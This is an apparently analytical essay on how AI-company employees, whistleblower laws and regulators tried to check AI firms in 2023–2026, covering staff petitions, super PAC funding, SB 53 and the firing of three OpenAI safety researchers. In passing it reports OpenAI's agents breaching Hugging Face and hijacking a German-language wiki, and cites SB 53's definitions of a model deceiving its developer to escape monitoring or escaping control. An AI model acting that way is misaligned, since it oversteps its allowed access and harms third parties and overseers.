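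An employee also needs enough savings to be able to leave, but even with savings she gives up any shares she hasn't yet received. If she is due $1 million in shares in equal parts over four years and quits after one, she gives up $750,000. She will find it easier to go if she never counted on that money.

Red lines are the least developed of these conditions. 80,000 Hours tells people to be ready to quit but leaves them to decide what would justify it. Carlsmith wrote down some of his red lines before he started at Anthropic. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely as long as he speaks only for himself. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and a reader asked under what conditions.

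His line about writing is useful, but only he will judge whether Anthropic has crossed it, and by then he will have spent months or years among its staff. A firmer line would be one that a friend outside the company could check. For example, a researcher joining the Superalignment team in 2023 could have promised to leave if the team did not receive half of its computing power within a year.

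## Can employees restrain a company where its board could not?

Fortune (2023) concluded that OpenAI's staff defeated the board in November 2023 by threatening to leave in large numbers. If employees can force a company to take back its chief executive, perhaps they can also force it to withhold a dangerous model. Nobody has tried exactly that, but in 2026 staff at OpenAI and its rivals campaigned over military contracts, political donations and the pace of AI development.

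### The Pentagon letters

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that strike without direct human oversight. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and staff at both companies signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same terms. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified each signature but let people stay anonymous. More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of February 26, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the total later reached nearly 900.

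The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a tactic that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". That is a good reason for a public letter. But the letter showed OpenAI's employees what Google's employees thought, and it was executives who were negotiating with the Pentagon.

Altman seemed to agree with his staff at first. He said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, as Axios reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Then, on February 27, the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing, and within hours OpenAI had agreed to its own deal.

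In the backlash that followed, Claude went to the top of Apple's App Store, which suggested that some customers were leaving ChatGPT in protest, and people chalked criticism on the pavement outside OpenAI's offices. Within days Altman conceded in a memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new terms would prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through location records and other data that the government can buy. Military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a separate contract change.

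Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance but pointed out that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. Legal experts also doubted how far anyone could enforce the limits. Some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to them. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left the company over the deal.

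Google's staff had less success. In April, hundreds of its AI researchers asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). Google signed a classified deal the same day (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts thought this placed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock reads the contract as even requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

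Google's employees had won this kind of fight before. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had since weakened workers' position, and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that people used to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind said that many colleagues didn't know about the new deal. By then Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, which the February letter had tried to prevent.

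Staff at both companies objected to much the same thing, but only OpenAI made concessions. The most obvious difference is that OpenAI was also losing customers and public goodwill, while Google's deal attracted much less attention. These two cases are weak evidence that employees' objections work best when customers share them. Fortune (2026) suggested that some of Altman's public defence of the deal that weekend was meant to calm his own staff, so the employees probably did matter.

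Google had also quietly dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. That routine review stopped a weapons project, but a letter with about a thousand signatures did not stop Google's larger contract.

### Brockman's super PAC

OpenAI's staff next challenged Greg Brockman, the company's president and one of its founders. He and his wife Anna had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who favour strict AI regulation. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.) By spring 2026 they had paid half.

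In May, employees raised this at a tense meeting with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and pressed him to explain the company's connection to the group. OpenAI replied publicly on June 1 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026): "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It added that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity and that the company did not direct the super PAC.

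Several researchers welcomed this, and one was pleased that staff could now show the post to congressional aides. But the post changed no company policy, since Lehane had already told employees in February that OpenAI would not fund super PACs, as Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. It also left out that Lehane had advised on setting the group up, as Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out. The head of an affiliated organisation had also texted Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied ever receiving money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved.

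The more important result came out in the autumn, when the New York Times reported that Brockman would not pay the other $25 million. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credited the staff. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, put more weight on the public's growing hostility to AI and to the super PAC.

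The dates support Lovely's account. Brockman told colleagues on Slack in June that he had "no plans to donate more at this time", and that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". That was a few weeks after the meeting with Lehane, and well before about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the group's money. Staff were not the only source of pressure, since the press was already asking awkward questions in May, but Brockman addressed his apology to staff.

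This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of employees changing what a powerful person at an AI company did. The change was unusually easy to win, though, because the money was Brockman's own and his keeping it cost OpenAI nothing.

Employees may have changed a company decision in the same weeks. They had told OpenAI they were disappointed that it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI then withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Transformer reported this sequence but did not claim that the complaints caused the switch.

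### Employees who paid for the other side

In July, WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter AI rules. The PAC started in June with money from technology workers, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) described it as a direct response to Leading the Future.

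Almost all of that money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave $200,000, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Three colleagues gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe told WIRED he feared his four years of research on AI's harms would "have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

The Brockmans' $25 million was more than 100 times what the seven gave. Guardrails Alliance had received about $742,000 in total by the end of June, compared with almost $76 million for Leading the Future's main super PAC. Altman did not respond publicly to the donations. The donations can't explain Brockman's retreat, because he wrote his Slack message before WIRED's report.

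The donors acted as wealthy private citizens with expert knowledge of AI, and they made no request that OpenAI could refuse. High pay gives OpenAI's staff a reason to protect the company's value, as it did in 2023, but it also lets a research engineer put $200,000 into politics. The donors' job titles may have mattered more than their money, because a legislator who is told that AI rules are unnecessary can now reply that OpenAI's own safety researchers are donating to get them passed.

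### Pacing the Frontier

By far the largest campaign began on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face. Employees of several frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace that progress deliberately.

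The signatories thought that such tools did not yet exist. A government that wanted every company to slow down would need a way to check that each one, including those in China, had done so. Otherwise the companies that did slow down would fall behind. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some experts compared this to nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits because it can verify the other's.

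The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, propose a law, name the danger sign that should trigger a slowdown, or promise to do anything themselves if Washington ignored them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, called the statement progress but "a far cry from real candor". He wanted it to mention an option to stop. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed with much of this but thought that the word "stop" would have put off many signatories. He was probably right, because the milder wording attracted people who rarely sign the same thing, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

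The list had 1,134 names on the first day and later reached 1,324, according to Willison. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but their staff were not forcing them to accept something unwelcome. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language. Anthropic had called for a mechanism of this kind in June.

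The number of signatures is also less impressive as a share of staff. Mowshowitz quoted Andrew Trask, who divided early signatures by LinkedIn employee counts and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and DeepMind. OpenAI's total eventually rose to 394, or just under 4 percent, compared with about 97 percent for the 2023 letter. According to the copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories stayed anonymous, although two of their employers had endorsed the text.

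One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, but that this one was aimed at a government with little interest in giving up control over AI. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful, because officials who can't judge the technology themselves need a credible signal before they act.

It is hard to find anything a company did because of the petition. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), but the Hugging Face breach could explain that as well as the petition could. No group of employees had asked OpenAI to pause its own model training, but Altman said the accident had also made it do so.

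### Statements and decisions

| Campaign | Statement that followed | Decision that changed |
|---|---|---|
| February letter, at OpenAI | Altman said he shared Anthropic's red lines | OpenAI signed anyway, then agreed to add limits on surveillance |
| April letter, at Google | A memo on responsible AI that didn't mention the deal | None |
| Pressure over Leading the Future | OpenAI's post of June 1 | Brockman kept back $25 million; OpenAI switched bills in Illinois, perhaps for other reasons |
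| Gifts to Guardrails Alliance | None | None at OpenAI |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic | None that anyone can trace to it |

Statements have some value because staff can quote them back at the company later. But they are easy to make, and Altman's remark about red lines held for about a day.

In each case where OpenAI did change a decision, a shareholder who cared only about money could have agreed with the employees. The new surveillance terms let OpenAI keep its contract and helped it with angry customers, and cutting off Leading the Future removed an embarrassment. In 2023, too, staff, investors and Microsoft all wanted Altman back.

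A demand to delay a profitable model would be very different. Suppose an employee holds $2 million in shares and a six-month delay would cut their value by 10 percent. She would lose $200,000 if the campaign succeeded. As in 2023, her own signature would barely affect the outcome, so she would worry more about her colleagues. If 10,000 of them hold as much as she does, the campaign would put $2 billion of their money at risk. By signing, she would seem to be risking everyone's savings, as employees who refused to sign did in 2023.

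Such a campaign could still succeed if enough people expected it to, but it would start from a much worse position. OpenAI aims to go public in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), so its staff may soon have more to lose.

The threat to leave would also be weaker than in 2023, when the staff could all have gone to Microsoft. Someone who quits today because OpenAI is moving too fast will find that the obvious employers are racing too, so her departure might hurt OpenAI but would not slow the field. AI also does more of the work now. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its code. Mowshowitz expects employees of AI companies to lose leverage over time, and urged them to use it now.

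Employees may also have become more cautious. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang. The company said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, but they said it was punishing them for speaking out, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

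A few senior scientists who refused to train a model could delay it more than hundreds of signatures would, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees' support could also help a board. The directors in 2023 had little idea how the staff would react, whereas OpenAI's safety committee now knows that 394 employees wanted the option of going slower. But those employees asked for a slowdown that would bind every company at once. They have never agreed to the sacrifice they would have to make if the committee held back one of OpenAI's models while rivals released theirs.

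## Why did whistleblower protection become a priority?

A whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing or danger at their own organisation, can supply facts, whereas a petition shows what employees think. OpenAI's directors badly needed facts in 2023 and got many of them from Murati and Sutskever, who kept their part secret. According to Toner, many employees feared retaliation from Altman.

The law gave these insiders little protection. Altman allegedly told Murati that a new model could skip a safety review, which OpenAI's own rules required but no US law did. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the most important legal protection for staff at the leading AI companies was California's general whistleblower law, which covers only reports of lawbreaking. An employee who told a government agency about a dangerous but legal decision could lose her job and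 have no clear legal claim.

Bullock and Arnold imagined a company whose safety tests show that users can trick its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds weak safeguards, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. After a disaster, a creative prosecutor might find a crime in this, but an employee can't know beforehand whether one will. Bullock and Arnold also thought the US government had few other ways to learn about such a model. Even in the heavily regulated securities industry, the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

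### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the press revealed one reason former employees had said so little about OpenAI. The company pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that had no end date and covered even facts that were already public. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

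OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the agreements. But as Bullock and Arnold pointed out, the promise did not change the law that had allowed them, and any other AI company could still try the same thing. A court might refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but few people would want to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". AIWI, a Berlin group that supports AI whistleblowers, credits Kokotajlo with setting it in motion. The signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

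1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by taking away money people have earned.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. Support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

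Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless but offering few details. The criticism is partly unfair, because people who say confidentiality agreements silence them can't easily publish confidential details. Still, the letter gave the public no specific danger to judge, so its effect depended on whether companies and lawmakers took up the four commitments.

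In July 2024, whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They argued that its agreements could have discouraged employees from talking to federal regulators, which a company may not do even if it has legitimate secrets to protect. The Information reported that OpenAI has since removed the policy that made employees' equity depend on their silence. No outcome of the complaint appears to be public.

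### What SB 53 protects

California lawmakers were already working on whistleblower protection. SB 1047, the AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024, would have protected employees who warned the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. A California Assembly analysis described its successor, SB 53, as much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and its whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026.

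The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "covered employees" as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Covered employees can report a danger even if nobody has broken the law, while other employees can report only violations of law, under California's older rules.

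Nobody yet knows how many people are covered. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock works, the group could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who study catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. Contractors fall outside both sets of rules, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous weaknesses. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

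The law also covers only companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two companies publicly known to be above that threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

The danger itself has to be very large. It must involve a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

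- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI pointed out that this leaves out a cyberattack directed by a person, however much damage it does. A risk of 49 deaths would also fall below the threshold, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers serious danger to even one person. An employee would struggle to estimate the number of deaths from a new kind of risk, and she may lose her protection if she guesses wrong.

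So Bullock and Arnold's imagined employee might still have no right to report the danger itself, because people would direct the attacks and the two lawyers estimate the damage at only tens of millions of dollars. But she could probably report the false statements about testing. SB 53 forbids companies from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and it requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow the safety framework they publish. Any employee who reasonably believes a company has broken these rules can report it under the older law. This may prove more useful than the special protection for covered employees, because employees can recognise a broken promise more easily than a catastrophe.

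Covered employees can report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They have no explicit protection if they go to the press, even in an emergency. LawAI was unsure whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

The larger companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

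If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can temporarily block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

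These rights are strong in court, but the official fine is small. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. The $10,000 maximum is about 0.5 percent of what Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign. A large company would worry far more about damages from a lawsuit.

Parts of the law would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. If OpenAI's published framework had required the safety review that Altman allegedly tried to avoid, skipping it would have been illegal, and Murati could have reported it to the directors without going through Altman. But anonymity might not have protected her, since few people knew about the episode and LawAI found no explicit rule against trying to identify an internal whistleblower. The law still wouldn't cover most of the directors' other complaints, such as that Altman misled them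 about a venture fund and a colleague's opinion, because these didn't put 50 lives at risk.

It is too early to say how much employees use SB 53. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about their reports every year, starting in January 2027.

### Congress and the European Union

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. It would also protect those who report security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a model. Employees could not sign these rights away, which would have directly addressed OpenAI's exit agreements.

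Sayidali and colleagues thought the bill was most likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed an amendment to the defence bill with nearly identical protections that also covered contractors. The House had passed its version by mid-October, but Cooper and Burke (2026) could cite only a committee's version from the Senate in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

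Another draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower rules. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, employees in California could lose SB 53's protections and have to rely on the federal rules. That might help someone worried about a danger below California's high threshold, but it could leave employees worse off if the federal remedies were weaker.

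Since November 2025, people have been able to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office through an online tool, anonymously if they wish. Legal protection from retaliation was not due to start until August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but she could not easily use European law against a Californian employer that fired her for it.

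| | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of law | In force |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, plus contractors in the defence bill version | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses and violations | Still a proposal in mid-October |
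| EU AI Act | Employees, contractors and others who work with a company | Breaches of the Act | Reporting tool open; protection due from August 2026 |

The Information reported that AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own whistleblowing policies. Such policies can tell employees where to report concerns, but the company that writes the policy also decides how to apply it.

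### Three dismissals in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

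OpenAI wrote that "a thorough investigation found" that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not specify the violations or connect them with METR.

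The three researchers gave different accounts of what they had heard from the company. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

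Wang's case was about her access to an executive's inbox, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their joint letter that she had asked to have the access removed, that the IT department had failed to do so, and that she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. So it is too simple to say that OpenAI fired all three for talking to outsiders.

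The researchers sent the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied leaking information for a press article about AI designs that are harder to monitor, and said the article had undermined their own work. They also wrote that colleagues were spreading rumours about a shared board-level memo, which the company had never raised with them. They asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the access it had promised, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

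The dispute is largely about whether clear rules existed at the time. OpenAI called its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may have had firm rules about its technical secrets and vague ones about what METR needed to know. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a rule or the company changed its mind about what it would tolerate.

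OpenAI had given a similar reason for firing Aschenbrenner in 2024, saying he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. But by his account, the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him because of his memo about its security. He also said OpenAI had questioned him about his loyalty and his actions during the board crisis. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, thought that if this was true, the company had fired him for being a whistleblower and had been hiding important information from its own board. OpenAI later said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

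### Would the law cover a conversation with METR?

Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees under SB 53, because both worked on serious safety incidents. Depending on what they knew, they might have had reason to think OpenAI had broken the law or created a catastrophic danger. But METR is a private nonprofit, neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI, so disclosures to it are not protected under SB 53 or California's older law.

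Bullock reached the same conclusion about disclosures to outside safety groups. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), he knew of no law that protected such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this didn't make the firings right, and that he would wait to judge them until more was known. The federal bill would not protect these disclosures either, because it covers only reports to government officials or inside the company.

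Korbak would say that he was doing his job, not blowing the whistle. That is a good moral defence but a weak legal one, because employers in California can generally fire people without giving a reason. The researchers would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI punished them for a protected report, such as a warning to their managers about a serious danger. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. The researchers' letter describes a lot of internal discussion but no report to a government agency.

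The dismissed employees might have been safer taking the same facts to the state. Nolan reported that, in the week the dismissals became public, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena about its cybersecurity incidents. California law protects employees who report legal violations to a public body investigating those violations.

But the attorney general may be a poor substitute for METR. LawAI warned that his office has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that state agencies need more technical expertise. METR has the expertise but no legal power over OpenAI. An employee with a worrying test result must therefore choose between officials who may not understand it and experts she has no protected right to tell. The second commitment in the Right to Warn letter would have avoided this by including an independent expert organisation,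 but lawmakers left that part out.

### Koch's argument and OpenAI's secrets

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), AIWI co-founder Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argued that the dismissals showed why AI companies can't be left to supervise themselves. On September 12, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. About two weeks later, Brockman signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside evaluator. By Koch's account, OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after that.

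Koch also described how OpenAI had handled earlier accidents. It disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. It then kept quiet for weeks about its agents' hijacking of a German-language wiki, until outside investigators discovered it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Koch concluded that under a voluntary system, companies disclose only what they want to.

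The delays are better evidence for this argument than the dismissals, because Koch had to rely on reports of why OpenAI fired the researchers. Even if every accusation against the three researchers were true, the delays would still show that a company can withhold important information about an accident. Koch's reading is unsurprising because he campaigns for whistleblowers, but this point doesn't require readers to trust the researchers over OpenAI.

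OpenAI also has good reasons to control what its staff share. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that some of the disputed information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help a rival or a hacker, even if the employee meant well and the evaluator was careful. Bullock and Arnold warned that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. Many people who want AI companies to guard their models against theft would also want them to enforce strict confidentiality rules.

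Confidentiality and whistleblowing need not conflict as often as companies suggest. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025), which Koch co-wrote, argues that lawmakers can design protections that avoid violating trade secrets. AIWI runs a service that connects insiders anonymously with independent experts, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. An employee could use it to check whether a concern is serious before deciding whether to report it.

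A law could go further and protect disclosures to a few named evaluators, provided they met strict security standards and received only what they needed to assess a danger. OpenAI could still discipline someone who sent METR unrelated trade secrets, but it would have to show that this was the real reason for the discipline.

Even that would not settle every case. Sayidali and colleagues described a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denied the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing.

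## Did the case for outside regulation become stronger?

Whistleblower laws help only if somebody outside the company can act on what employees report. After the OpenAI crisis, many people concluded that the government had to fill this role. Within weeks, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury argued in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that the crisis showed companies can't police themselves. In 2024, Toner and McCauley also argued that the failure of self-governance at OpenAI showed the need for government rules.

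But the board's failure alone doesn't justify outside regulation, because a government could do no better or could do harm. Landemore and Tasioulas blamed the crisis on unaccountable directors, yet they had even less hope for "the sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation" and wanted more democratic companies instead. Some people in EA had once preferred companies to governments. In a 2018 talk, *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, Jade Leung argued that companies were better suited to solving collective problems around AI and had the right incentives to do it. The board's defeat counts against her claim about incentives, but it doesn't show whether officials are any more capable.

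The case for a regulator depends on more than how often boards fail, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2 of the next 100 major models are too dangerous to release. A company's board would have a 10 percent chance of stopping each one and a regulator a 40 percent chance, but the regulator would also wrongly block 5 percent of the 98 safe models. On average, the regulator would stop 0.6 more dangerous models than the board, and about five safe ones. It would be worth having only if releasing a dangerous model did more than about eight times as much harm as blocking a safe one. People who fear a catastrophe will think the harm is far greater than that. The crisis is evidence about only one of these numbers, the board's 10 percent.

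### What Toner asked for

Toner already supported regulation before the crisis. She had called for the US government to act on AI the month before, according to IMD's *The future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity*. Her later proposals were more detailed. In an April 2024 TED talk, summarised in OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*, she asked for mandatory disclosure, outside auditors and incident reports like those that follow plane crashes. That September she told a Senate subcommittee that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) also proposes a federal authority to license auditors, more technical experts in government, clearer liability for harm and stronger whistleblower protection.

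| Proposal | Related failure in 2023 | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose how they test models and manage risks | Altman allegedly gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Directors could have compared what he told them with what the company had told the government |
| Licensed outside auditors | Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its safety review | An auditor could have found out, and the directors could have cited the finding without exposing Murati |
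| Incident reports | None known, since no accident led to the firing | Little in 2023, but a great deal after the Hugging Face breach in 2026 |
| More experts in government | The directors had no expert authority to turn to | Something, if that authority had also had power to act |

Under these proposals, the directors still would not have learned who owned the startup fund or whether Altman was misreporting McCauley's views, and employees could still have threatened to leave. The proposals address the board's lack of information but do little to give it effective power.

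That was partly deliberate. On The TED AI Show, Toner said she was most excited about policies that reveal what AI can do, because experts disagree so much about where it is heading. She praised a rule in President Biden's October 2023 executive order that required companies to report information about advanced models but not to get government approval to build them. She told the Senate that such information would let the government increase oversight later, perhaps quickly. In *Helen Toner Speaks*, Mowshowitz thought she had no great answer, other than force, to how governments could get companies to cooperate.

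In their Economist reply, Taylor and Summers disputed Toner and McCauley's account of OpenAI, but agreed that government regulation was essential and said that OpenAI supported it. Altman had told the Senate much the same in May 2023, when he favoured safety tests before release and some kind of licensing (Fortune, 2024). This general support did not extend to California's SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed within three months of the reply, arguing that Congress should handle the matter instead.

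### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

SB 1047 would have covered only models that passed the same computing threshold as SB 53 and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a report on any safety incident within 72 hours. California's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a company from breaking these rules.

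Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and thought this could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

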